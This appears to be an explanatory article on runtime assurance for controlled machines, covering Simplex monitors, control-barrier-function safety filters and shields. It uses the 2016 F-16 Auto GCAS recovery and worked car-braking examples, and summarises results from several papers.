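# Runtime monitors that veto operator commands and the assurance they provide

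## What is a runtime monitor with a veto, and what is it meant to assure?

A runtime monitor with a veto checks the commands going to a machine or computer system while it runs, and blocks or changes any command that would lead to harm. The commands may come from a human operator, conventional software or a neural network. Engineers have built such monitors into aircraft, cars, spacecraft and walking robots, and in aerospace they usually call the technique run time assurance. The monitor can be a small program with one job, far simpler than whatever it checks, so engineers can hope to prove it correct, which they can't hope to do for a pilot or a large neural network.

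A well-documented veto took place over Arizona on 5 May 2016. A student pilot from an allied air force was practising combat manoeuvres in an F-16 fighter, with an instructor in a second jet. The student passed out in a turn of more than eight times the force of gravity, and the jet went into a dive. *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016), on the aviation news site The Aviationist, describes the jet as 55 degrees nose down, in full afterburner, at more than 600 knots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the field, reports that it fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude", and the instructor radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), then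 less than two years in service on the F-16, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The aircraft in this story is the plant, the control engineer's word for the thing being controlled. The student was the primary controller, the person or system that normally gives the commands. The monitor checks each command against the state of the plant before the command takes effect. On the F-16, the monitor is software that keeps predicting the jet's path and comparing it with a stored map of the terrain. The backup controller, which performed the roll and pull, is a simple controller that takes over after a veto and is trusted to keep the plant safe. Some authors treat the switch between the two controllers as a separate part called the decision logic, but "monitor" in the broad sense includes it.

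The student never ordered a dive. In *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, an account from the US Air Force's press office, he told Thuloweit that when he woke, he seemed not to have moved his hands on the controls at all. Auto GCAS could not distinguish a fainted pilot from a reckless one, and did not need to, because it worked from the aircraft's motion and the shape of the ground. It could also use only the controls its designers had given it. The Aviationist points out that these do not include the throttle, so the recovery had to work at whatever engine power the student had left on.

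### Warnings, stops and vetoes

A veto blocks, replaces or alters a command so that it does not take effect as given. The voice in the cockpit was only a warning. A warning adds information but leaves the command alone, so it protects only someone who can hear it, believe it and act on it in time. The student came round to the instructor calling "recover", saw the ground and began to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already started the manoeuvre.

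Hospitals make a similar distinction. When a doctor orders a test or a drug by computer, the software may show a prompt that the doctor can dismiss, with or without typing a reason, or it may refuse the order. The review *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* calls the prompt a soft stop and the refusal a hard stop. "Soft warning" is a clearer name for the prompt, because it doesn't block the order. The meaning of "hard stop" also varies. Under the definition in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a hard stop may let the clinician continue after some substantial step, such as calling a pharmacist. In the strict sense, a hard stop is a block the operator cannot pass, and a block with a way round it gives a weaker guarantee. Soft warnings can still be useful, and the intensive care review cites an association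 between drug alerts and a 22% fall in prescribing errors.

Auto GCAS fits neither hospital category well. It is not strictly a hard stop, because the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off. It also differs from a soft warning. An ignored warning leaves the dangerous command in force, but Auto GCAS carries out the recovery unless the pilot interrupts it, so it can protect a pilot who is unconscious.

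Designers must also decide when the primary controller regains control of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor unlatched if it returns control as soon as the condition that triggered it clears, and latched if it holds control until the plant meets a separate release condition. That condition might be a fixed time on the backup controller, a particular configuration of the plant, or a decision by a human who has looked into the problem. Unlatched switching keeps interventions short, but the system may switch rapidly between controllers near the safety boundary, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. Latching avoids this but locks out the primary controller for longer. Auto GCAS latches briefly, holding the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

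### Origins in the Simplex architecture

The standard design for such systems came from the problem of updating factory software without stopping the factory. In the early 1990s Lui Sha, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, began developing the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches control from an unverified primary controller to a verified backup. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, explain the need for it with a story from industry. A research department had found a way to improve a plant's yield and had shown on a pilot line that it worked. The plant never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, the last attempt to change that code had brought the process down, and the line manager did not want to try again.

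The usual protection against computer failure was to run copies of a program on several machines and act on the majority's output, but this did not help here because copies share their bugs. Sha and colleagues also identify an "upgrade paradox" in voting. If engineers upgrade a minority of the machines, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect; if they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Simplex avoids this problem by monitoring what the new software does to the plant. The new software runs the plant while it stays within its safe operating limits, and the old, trusted controller takes over when the plant is about to leave them. The team demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited audiences to put any bug they liked into the control program while it ran, and the rod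 stayed up. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, later applied the design to a process that semiconductor makers use to deposit thin films.

Sha gave the general argument in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The lecture slides by Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lay out the small model of reliability behind it. Complexity breeds bugs, effort removes them, and every budget is finite. So let the chance that a program runs for one unit of time without failing be

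R = e^(−C/E),

where C is the program's logical complexity (roughly, how many cases someone must check to be sure it is correct) and E is the effort spent on it.

Suppose a program has complexity C = 1 and the budget is E = 10. If the team spends the whole budget on one version, its reliability is 0.905. If the team splits the budget among three independent versions and takes a majority vote, each version is much less reliable, and the vote succeeds with probability 0.833. (With a much larger budget, the vote is more reliable than the single version.) If the team writes two versions, gives each half the budget, and adds a perfect test that detects when the first has failed and switches to the second, reliability is 0.967 when the versions are equally complex and 0.996 when the second is a tenth as complex as the first. Making the fallback simpler therefore removes most of the remaining failures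 without increasing the budget.

These numbers make the design look better than it is, because they rest on the assumptions that the two versions fail independently and that the test never errs. According to Foo, Sha acknowledged that neither assumption is easy to meet in practice. The second matters more here because, in a Simplex system, the monitor performs that test.

Sorting shows how a test can be nearly perfect. Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the hypothetical example of a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one, bubble sort. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list, but a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any. When the fast program finishes, a single pass through the list shows whether the items are in order. If they are not,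 or if the program overruns its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, however bad the fast program is, and is usually produced quickly.

Controlling a physical machine is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a given steering or thrust command is correct. Sha's monitor instead checks something easier, which is whether the backup controller could still recover the machine after the command. If there is doubt, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise it lets the command through, even if a different command would have been better. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software is new and elaborate. The aircraft also has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within the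 range of conditions that the old laws can handle.

### What there is to assure

Commercial aviation shows why runtime monitors are useful. Regulators there expect a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to log a billion hours, so nobody can establish such a figure by flight testing. Proof methods work poorly on large, intricate software and do not apply to pilots at all. With the Simplex design, engineers instead prove that the monitor and the backup controller are sound. That proof does not become harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it each time someone changes the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor should raise confidence in a system whose primary controller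 already deserves some, not substitute for that confidence.

They also distinguish four terms that people often confuse. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. Validation determines whether it meets its users' needs. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system does what it is meant to do. Certification determines whether a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for its class. A monitor can pass verification and fail validation. For example, one that provably never lets an aircraft descend below 500 feet would meet that requirement but prevent the aircraft from landing.

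That imaginary monitor's error is a false veto, an intervention against a command that would have done no harm. Aviation calls this a nuisance activation. The opposite error is a missed violation, a harmful command that the monitor lets through. A monitor can trivially eliminate missed violations by blocking every command, or false vetoes by blocking none, so a figure for one error means little without a figure for the other. The right balance depends on the system being controlled. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, or at worst makes them take the stairs, so its designers can accept many false vetoes to avoid closing the door on someone. A fighter jet that pulls up for no reason may ruin an attack.

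False vetoes are also hard to count, because the definition depends on what would have happened without the veto, and the veto prevents anyone from finding out. Even in the Arizona case, the instructor told Airman Magazine, in *Point Of Recovery*, that when he saw the jet climb away he could not tell whether Auto GCAS had acted or the student had woken in time. The recording from the cockpit display later showed which had happened.

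### Does it matter who gives the commands?

In theory, it does not matter who or what issues a command, because a proof that holds for every possible command holds for those from a pilot, a neural network or an attacker. Sha remarks that the sorting system would still be provably correct if a human did the sorting, and gives the example of a patient who can press a button for more morphine, a potentially lethal drug, after major surgery. The patient is an "impossible to verify component", yet the pump must be safe whatever the patient does. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) uses a Simplex design to protect machinery when malware has taken over its main controller.

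In practice, the guarantee also depends on whether the operator can turn the monitor off. An F-16 pilot can turn off Auto GCAS. During its development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so, and Hobbs and colleagues report that having the switch helped pilots trust the system. A neural network in the pilot's place would have no such switch unless its designers supplied one. When a human is in command, the protection therefore depends partly on that person's opinion of the monitor, which the proof does not include.

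AI systems that do open-ended work raise a different difficulty. The proof needs a model of the plant, an exact statement of which states count as harm, and a backup action that works from any state the plant may be in. Auto GCAS has the mechanics of flight, a terrain map and the pull-up. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees derived from the model are invalid when the real plant departs significantly from it. If an AI agent is in charge of a company's email and bank accounts, nobody has equations for how its recipients will react. Deciding whether a message "contains private data" takes judgement, because the answer depends on meaning. Once the message has been sent, there may be no backup action that can retrieve it.

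## How does switching to a backup controller guarantee safety, whoever gives the commands?

Hobbs and colleagues use a running example of a car driving straight at a wall. It has everything a safety guarantee needs: exact equations of motion, a clear harm, and a backup action (braking). Let x be the car's position in metres, with the wall at x = 0 and x negative before the car reaches it. Let v be the car's speed towards the wall in metres per second, and let u be the acceleration the driver commands, from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle).

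The constraint set contains the states in which the plant is not currently breaking any rule. For the car, this means every state with x ≤ 0, at any speed. A car two feet from the wall moving at 100 miles per hour is in the set because it has not hit anything yet. A monitor that waited for the car to leave the set would not act until the car hit the wall.

The monitor must instead test whether the car can still stop. Under full braking, a car with speed v travels v²/2 before it comes to rest, so it stops in time if v²/2 is no more than −x, the distance to the wall. Multiplying by two and moving everything to one side gives

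h = −2x − v² ≥ 0 (for v above 0).

The number h is twice the gap that would remain between the car and the wall after an emergency stop. A stationary or reversing car is safe anywhere short of the wall, so for those speeds the test is whether x is no greater than 0.

The states that pass this test form the safe set, the part of the constraint set from which the car can obey the rule forever. The safe set is forward invariant under full braking, meaning that a car that starts in the set and brakes fully never leaves it. As the car brakes, its distance to the wall and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so h does not change.

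A safe set depends on the controller as well as on the plant. If the backup controller could brake only half as hard, the car would need v² metres to stop instead of v²/2, and many states would no longer be in the safe set. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any permissible way of driving can achieve. No driver can do better than full braking, so for this car the kernel is the set where h is at least 0. From any state outside it, a crash is certain, even if the car has not yet reached the wall. A monitor can use a safe set smaller than the kernel and keep its guarantee, but it will then veto some harmless commands.

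### The algorithm and its proof

Hobbs and colleagues call the simplest version of the design a region-based Simplex filter. Before the system runs, engineers choose a safe set inside the constraint set and a backup controller that keeps the plant in that safe set. At every update, the monitor then does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the plant will reach by the next update if the command takes effect.
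2. If the predicted state lies in the safe set, it passes the command on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it applies the backup controller's command instead.

In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022) build the same rule into a software toolkit. A designer supplies the constraints, the equations of motion and the backup controller.

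Suppose the car's monitor updates every 0.1 seconds. A command u held for that long moves the car to x + 0.1v + 0.005u and changes its speed to v + 0.1u. Putting these into the formula for h shows that, while the car is moving forwards, the command lowers h by

0.1(1 + u)(2v + 0.1u).

Under full braking, 1 + u is zero and h stays where it is. Any other command uses up some of the margin, as these cases show:

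| Position x | Speed v | h now | Command u | h after 0.1 s | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 (full throttle) | 1.13 | pass |
| −1.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 (full throttle) | −0.37 | brake instead |
| −1.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 (coast) | −0.05 | brake instead |
| −1.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.2 (gentle braking) | 0.01 | pass |

When the monitor brakes at x = −1.25, h stays at 0.25. In the last row, a fifth of full braking would have kept the car safe, but a driver who asked for full throttle gets an emergency stop, because the filter can only pass on the driver's command or replace it with the backup controller's.

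The proof is by induction. The plant is in the safe set at every update if it starts there and if, whenever it is there at one update, it is also there at the next. When the monitor passes a command, the predicted next state is in the safe set, so the plant stays in the set provided the model is accurate. When the monitor rejects a command, the backup controller takes over while the plant is still in the safe set and keeps it there.

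The monitor either passes or rejects every command, whoever gives it, so a safety argument that covers both cases doesn't require engineers to predict what a human will do. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to a safety filter for human racing drivers without explicitly modeling their intentions.

The proof shows only that the car will not hit the wall, not that it will get anywhere or that the monitor will seldom interfere. The guarantee holds only if the plant starts in the safe set, the prediction is right, and the backup controller keeps the plant in the safe set.

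### Why the monitor has to look one step ahead

The monitor needs the prediction because it updates only every 0.1 seconds. If it could act at every instant, it could leave out the prediction and apply the backup only when the plant reached the edge of the safe set. At x = −1.25 and v = 1.5, the car is in the safe set, so a monitor that tests only the current state lets the driver accelerate. At the next update h is −0.37, and full braking can only keep it at that value, so the car hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second with its brakes fully on.

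A monitor that tests only the current state therefore needs a margin, so it must apply the backup once h falls to some positive number ε or below. (Hobbs and colleagues print this condition, and its simulation-based counterpart, with the comparison reversed, which would trigger the backup while the car was comfortably safe. Their step-by-step algorithms are correct.) The margin must cover the largest drop in h that the driver could cause before the next update. At 1.5 metres per second, full throttle lowers h by 0.62, so ε must be at least 0.62. This margin makes the monitor intervene in some cases where the driver's command would have been safe. With the car 1.4 metres from the wall, h is 0.55, and the monitor brakes even if the driver only wants to coast, which would have left h at a safe 0.25.

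Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, measured how much the timing of the switch matters. The tests used a simulated robot that moved at a fixed speed among four round obstacles, with a primary controller designed to ignore them. The usual filter, which intervenes only at the edge of the safe set, prevented collisions in only 5 to 11 of every 100 runs, depending on the interval between updates. Borquez then enlarged the forbidden region to include every state from which the worst command and the worst disturbance could carry the robot out of the safe set within one interval. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86 of every 100.

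The remaining failures occurred even though the simulation gave the filter perfect sensing and an exact model. Borquez attributes them to the safe set, which came from a theory that assumes the backup controller can adjust its steering continuously. The simulated robot instead held each steering command for a full interval, so nothing ensured that the backup would keep it in the safe set. The paper's proof of safety takes that condition from the continuous theory. The car avoids the problem because full braking leaves h unchanged, even when held for a full interval.

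### Simulating the backup instead of mapping the safe set

School physics gives a formula for the car's safe set, but no such formula exists for most plants. Engineers can instead look for a quantity that always decreases while the backup controller is running, as the energy of a damped spring does, and use one of its levels as the boundary of a safe region. Regions found this way are often much smaller than the viability kernel. Computers can also map the safe set on a grid, but the grid for Borquez's robot, whose state has only three variables, had about five million points, and each additional variable multiplies that number.

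The alternative is to check, at each update, whether the backup controller would work from the plant's next state. This requires only a small backup set of states in which the plant can stay safely forever. For a car, these can be the states in which it has stopped. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can coast on a safe orbit. The simulation-based Simplex filter predicts the next state under the command, then simulates the backup controller from there for a fixed number of steps. It passes the command if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in the backup set.

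The car is again at x = −2, with the driver at full throttle. The command would take it to x = −1.845 at a speed of 1.6. Simulated braking from there stops the car after 1.28 metres, at x = −0.565, short of the wall, so the monitor allows the command. If the car starts at x = −1.25 instead, the same calculation puts the stopping point 0.185 metres beyond the wall, so the monitor brakes. In both cases, this monitor makes the same decision as the region-based filter without using the formula for h.

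The induction still works when the safe set is defined as all the states that pass the simulation. If the backup controller acts for one step from such a state, the plant moves one step along a path the monitor has already checked. The rest of that path is safe and ends in the backup set, where the backup controller holds the plant.

The simulation must be long enough for the car to stop, which takes 16 steps of 0.1 seconds from a speed of 1.6. If the monitor simulated only ten steps, the car would still be moving at 0.6 when the simulation ended, and the monitor would have to veto a harmless command. A longer simulation avoids such false vetoes, but it takes more computing time, and forecast errors grow with the number of steps.

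The choice between the two designs is therefore largely about when to do most of the computation. The region-based filter requires difficult computation in advance but only a quick check at run time. The simulation-based filter, used in Auto GCAS, handles complicated plants and changing surroundings better because engineers can update the simulation without recomputing a safe set.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues try to get both advantages in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). They compute many small safe regions in advance, each for a particular range of conditions, and the monitor assembles the relevant ones while the system runs. On a path-following robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

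Both designs also produce false vetoes for a reason unrelated to computing power. They judge a command by whether the backup would work immediately afterwards, even if the primary controller would not need it. Kim, Menon and colleagues show this in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) with a simulated robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed, and the backup controller moves the robot into a pocket at the side to hide. A simulation-based filter that checked one step ahead left the primary controller's command unchanged in 55.3% of steps. The robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal.

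A method called gatekeeper did better. It simulates the primary controller as well and looks for the longest time that this controller can stay in charge before a switch to the backup, provided that the switch would still succeed. It left the command alone in 87.5% of steps, and the robot hid once, then reached the goal. (A third method, which corrects commands instead of replacing them, managed only 28.8% and also failed to reach the goal.)

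The improvement depends on predicting what the primary controller will do. In the hallway, gatekeeper simulated up to ten seconds of that controller's future behaviour. Engineers can simulate a program this way, but not a human driver. If the primary controller departs from the forecast while the monitor is relying on it, the safety check no longer applies. The one-step filter uses only the present command, so its proof holds whoever gives the commands.

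### Dropping the verified backup

The designs so far need a verified backup controller, which can be hard to write. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. The backup controller may be a neural network, and may even be wrong, because the monitor checks each of the controller's plans before relying on it.

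At every step, the primary controller proposes a command, and the backup controller adds further commands meant to bring the plant to safety. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence would keep the plant safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command, which is the one the primary controller proposed. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

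The induction is now about the stored sequence. The system starts with a sequence that is safe for ever, and the monitor replaces it only with another that is safe for ever. Carrying out the first command of such a sequence leaves a remainder that is also safe for ever. The plant therefore stays safe whatever either controller proposes. A monitor that rejected everything would be just as safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the monitor never intervenes if every command from the primary controller leaves some way to safety, the backup controller always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

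Researchers tested the design on simulated F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, pointing at the centre, and the primary controller commanded each to fly straight across, which would have made them collide in the middle. The backup controller came from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its original lookup table took hundreds of gigabytes, and engineers had compressed a reduced version of it into neural networks, losing some accuracy. ACAS Xu had mostly been analysed with two aircraft at a time.

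With three aircraft, the neural networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, forcing long detours. Black-Box Simplex interfered much less, letting them pass 1,600 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone failed again, while Black-Box Simplex kept a separation of 1,500.5 feet. The aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

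The monitor showed that a plan was safe forever by checking that it ended with the aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart. Two aircraft moving apart on straight courses at constant speeds will never come closer again. This argument depends on all the aircraft following the plan.

Computing time is a greater concern. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, but one processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn would run less than four times faster than real time. It could then look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Jäger and colleagues warn that designs of this kind may miss their deadlines on small onboard computers. A missed deadline does not endanger the plant, because the stored sequence takes over, but the primary controller loses control for a reason unrelated to its command.

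The safety guarantee in Black-Box Simplex therefore depends on the monitor and its model of the plant being correct, rather than on a proof about the backup controller. The F-16 study assumed that the model was exact.

### Allowing for disturbances

Real plants are affected by wind, slopes, worn brakes and noisy sensors. Engineers usually model these as a disturbance whose value at any moment is unknown but whose size has a known limit. Suppose the car's true acceleration is u + w, where w can be anything between −0.2 and 0.2.

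A command now leads to a range of possible next states, called the reachable set. The monitor may pass the command only if the entire reachable set lies in the safe set. The safe set must also shrink, because full braking now guarantees a deceleration of only 0.8. In the worst case the car needs v²/1.6 metres to stop, so the test becomes −1.6x − v² ≥ 0. At a speed of 1.5, the car needs 1.41 metres to stop instead of 1.13.

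Both changes restrict the driver. At that speed, the original monitor allows full throttle until the car is 1.44 metres from the wall, while the cautious one forbids it from 1.80 metres. The extra vetoes apply even on a flat road with perfect brakes, where they are false. A larger limit on w would restrict the driver further, and a limit smaller than the real disturbance would void the guarantee.

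*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) states the general rule. The monitor allows a command if the plant would stay in the maximal robust safe set even under the worst disturbance, and otherwise switches to the robust backup controller. This set contains every state from which some controller can avoid failure under any disturbance within its limits. The paper's system uses a learned world model and estimates the size of the disturbance from data, so its guarantee can be no better than that estimate.

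To account for disturbances, a simulation-based monitor must replace its single simulated path with a tube containing every path the disturbances could produce. Mehmood and colleagues computed such tubes for seven simulated robots with simple linear dynamics. The calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain positions and speeds, and about 2 milliseconds with a new disturbance at each step. The tube widened over time, partly because a stored sequence of commands cannot react to what happens along the way. The F-16 study made no allowance for disturbances such as wind, and a separation of 1,500.5 feet exceeds the required 1,500 feet by only six inches.

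The tube is harder to compute for aircraft and other plants with nonlinear dynamics. Computers have to enclose each curved set of possible states in a simpler shape, which adds some impossible states, and the next step starts from the enlarged shape. The excess builds up until the tube touches an obstacle that no real path would reach. Jäger and colleagues identify this as a cause of premature switches to the backup. The guarantee still holds because the tube contains every real path, but the operator is restricted more than the physics requires.

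### Vetoing commands that would ruin the mission

The proof does not require the rule to be about collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) applies the idea to the high-level commands of a self-driving car's route planner. Such a command can be safe on the road and still prevent the car from completing its mission, for example by skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or using too much of the remaining fuel. The monitor simulates several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would get too close to a hazard or could no longer complete its mission. The fallback is to keep to the lane and slow down.

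In a driving simulator, a planner with faults injected into its commands completed 44% of its missions over 108 runs. With a Simplex monitor that checked only road safety, the success rate stayed at 44%, and the monitor detected none of the mission faults. The mission-level monitor raised the rate to 73%. In a test of 36 runs with a neural network giving the commands, it raised the rate from 28% to 75%, so the benefit did not depend on one particular planner.

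Looking four steps ahead instead of one raised the mission success rate from 52% to 72%, but looking eight steps ahead raised it only to 73%. When the planner had no faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands. That rate rose as the horizon grew from one step to six, then fell to 2% at eight. This erratic pattern suggests that the test was too small to establish how often the monitor rejects feasible commands.

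The fallback had taken over in all 30 of the runs that still failed, and 24 of those runs involved a failure of basic road safety. One would expect this from a monitor that checks a limited number of steps without requiring the path to end in a backup set. It can approve a command that leads to a state from which the fallback cannot recover, so the inductive proof does not apply. Missions also make a backup set harder to find, because a car that stops to avoid hitting the wall will never reach its next checkpoint.

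## How can a monitor correct a command instead of replacing the controller?

A safety filter changes an unsafe command only as much as needed to keep the plant in the safe set, whereas a Simplex monitor replaces the command outright. Engineers usually build a safety filter from a control barrier function. Like the car's h, this function is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, and some available command can always keep it from falling too fast. The filter lets h fall, but the maximum rate it allows shrinks to zero as h approaches zero.

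For the car, h = −2x − v². The position changes at the rate v and the speed at the rate u, so h changes at the rate −2v(1 + u). The limit on its fall is a function α(h) that is zero when h is zero and rises as h rises. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, where k is a constant the designer picks. With k = 1 per second, the filter permits a command u only if

−2v(1 + u) + h ≥ 0.

If the driver commands u_des, the filter solves this problem at every update:

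minimise (u − u_des)² over all u from −1 to 1, subject to −2v(1 + u) + h ≥ 0.

If the driver's command meets the constraint, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest command that does. At x = −1.25 and v = 1.5, h is 0.25, so 1 + u can be at most 0.25/3, which limits u to about −0.92. At x = −2 and the same speed, h is 1.75 and the limit is about −0.42, although a Simplex monitor would still pass full throttle there. The table shows what happens to a request for full throttle at 1.5 metres per second.

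| Distance to wall (m) | h | Simplex monitor applies | Filter with k = 1 applies | Filter with k = 5 applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1 | −0.42 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.92 | −0.58 |

The filter with k = 1 acts more gently than the Simplex monitor but much earlier. It starts to reduce full throttle 4.1 metres from the wall, while the Simplex monitor does not intervene until 1.44 metres. Most of those early corrections are false vetoes, because the car could have accelerated a little longer and still stopped. This fits the hallway tests by Kim and colleagues, in which the correcting method left the fewest commands unchanged.

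Correcting a command gives the operator a smoother ride than switching controllers. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial comparing these methods, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn that a switching monitor can chatter and move the plant erratically when the primary controller keeps commanding motion towards the boundary. Under the filter, if a driver holds full throttle from x = −2, h decays smoothly from 1.75 to 0.64 after one second and 0.24 after two, and the car slowly approaches the wall without touching it. *Safety with Agency* tested this kind of correction on human racing drivers because abrupt overrides can confuse them.

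### What the constraint has to satisfy

Hobbs and colleagues give two conditions under which the filter keeps the plant safe:

- **Invariance.** Any commands that meet the constraint keep the plant in the safe set.
- **Feasibility.** From every state in the safe set, some available command meets the constraint.

The car satisfies both conditions. When h reaches zero, the constraint prevents it from falling further, so the car cannot leave the safe set. More precisely, the constraint keeps h at or above its starting value multiplied by e^(−kt), which is never negative. The constraint is always feasible in the safe set because full braking makes its first term zero and h is at least zero there.

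A poorly chosen barrier function can easily leave the filter with no allowable command, even in a state from which the system can recover. Suppose a designer uses the distance to the wall, −x, as the barrier function instead of finding the safe set. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the command, so the constraint does not limit what the driver may do. The standard repair, which Ravaioli and colleagues include in their toolkit, is to build a further constraint from the rate of change of the first. With both constants set to 1, the car must then satisfy u ≤ −x − 2v. Four metres from the wall at 2.7 metres per second, this becomes u ≤ −1.4, which requires harder braking than the car can deliver. The filter therefore finds no solution, although full braking would stop the car with 35 centimetres to spare. Wang and colleagues name limits on the controls as a complication in designing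 barrier functions, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the optimisation finds no solution.

If the designer knows a valid safe set, the filter's proof needs no backup controller. None of the other three designs that Hobbs and colleagues compare has this advantage. Another version of the filter handles plants whose safe set nobody can write down. It simulates a backup controller, as Auto GCAS does, and constrains the current command so that the simulated path stays within the rules and ends in the backup set.

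The car has only one command to adjust, so it doesn't show how the optimisation can change part of a command and keep the rest. Hobbs and colleagues also consider a spacecraft that turns itself with three torques and must keep its rotational energy below a limit. Only the part of the torque along the current axis of rotation changes that energy. Provided no torque is at its limit, the nearest permitted command therefore removes some of that part and leaves the rest as the operator gave it, whereas a Simplex monitor would discard all three of the operator's torques.

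### Choosing how early to act

A larger constant k makes the filter's corrections later and more abrupt. With k = 5, the filter does not change the driver's command until the car is 1.73 metres from the wall. Raising k further can be unsafe because the proof assumes that the filter can revise its command at every instant, while the car's monitor updates only every 0.1 seconds. With k = 20, the filter would allow u = 0.67 at x = −1.25, and by the next update h would be −0.26 and a crash would be certain.

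*Safety with Agency* uses a form of the constraint that accounts for the interval between updates. It requires h at the next update to be at least (1 − a) times its present value, where a is above 0 and at most 1. With a = 1, the constraint only requires the next state to be safe, which is the Simplex monitor's test. The filter's early start therefore comes from the limit on how far h can fall between updates, not from the optimisation. Even with a = 1, the filter corrects the command differently. At x = −1.25, the Simplex monitor replaces full throttle with full braking, while the filter would apply u = −0.16, the least braking that keeps the car in the safe set.

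Disturbances tighten the constraint, just as they shrink the Simplex monitor's safe set, because the filter must find a command that meets the constraint for every disturbance within the stated limits. Hobbs and colleagues point out that when the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides, the filter has to check only the corners. For the car on a windy day, with a disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2, it checks only those two values. At x = −2 and v = 1.5, the highest command it allows drops from −0.42 to −0.68.

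### Shields and the games that produce them

Many rules concern events and their order, which a smooth function like h represents poorly. For example, a traffic light must turn red before the other road's light turns green. For such rules, computer scientists use a shield, a monitor computed automatically from a formal rule and a finite model of the plant.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for computer hardware that is too complex to verify or whose supplier will not release the design. Its example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain elaborate code for sensors, time of day and weather, but the shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes directly from one road to the other.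 Earlier enforcement monitors could halt a program that broke a rule or hold back its actions until they proved safe. A traffic light must always show a signal, so the shield has to correct a bad output immediately, without knowing what comes next.

Designers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) means that a tank's level always stays below 100. The method then treats the plant's surroundings as the opponent in a two-player game. The first player chooses the actions, and the opponent chooses everything the model leaves open. The first player wins by keeping to the rule forever, and the winning region is the set of states from which that player can do so whatever the opponent does.

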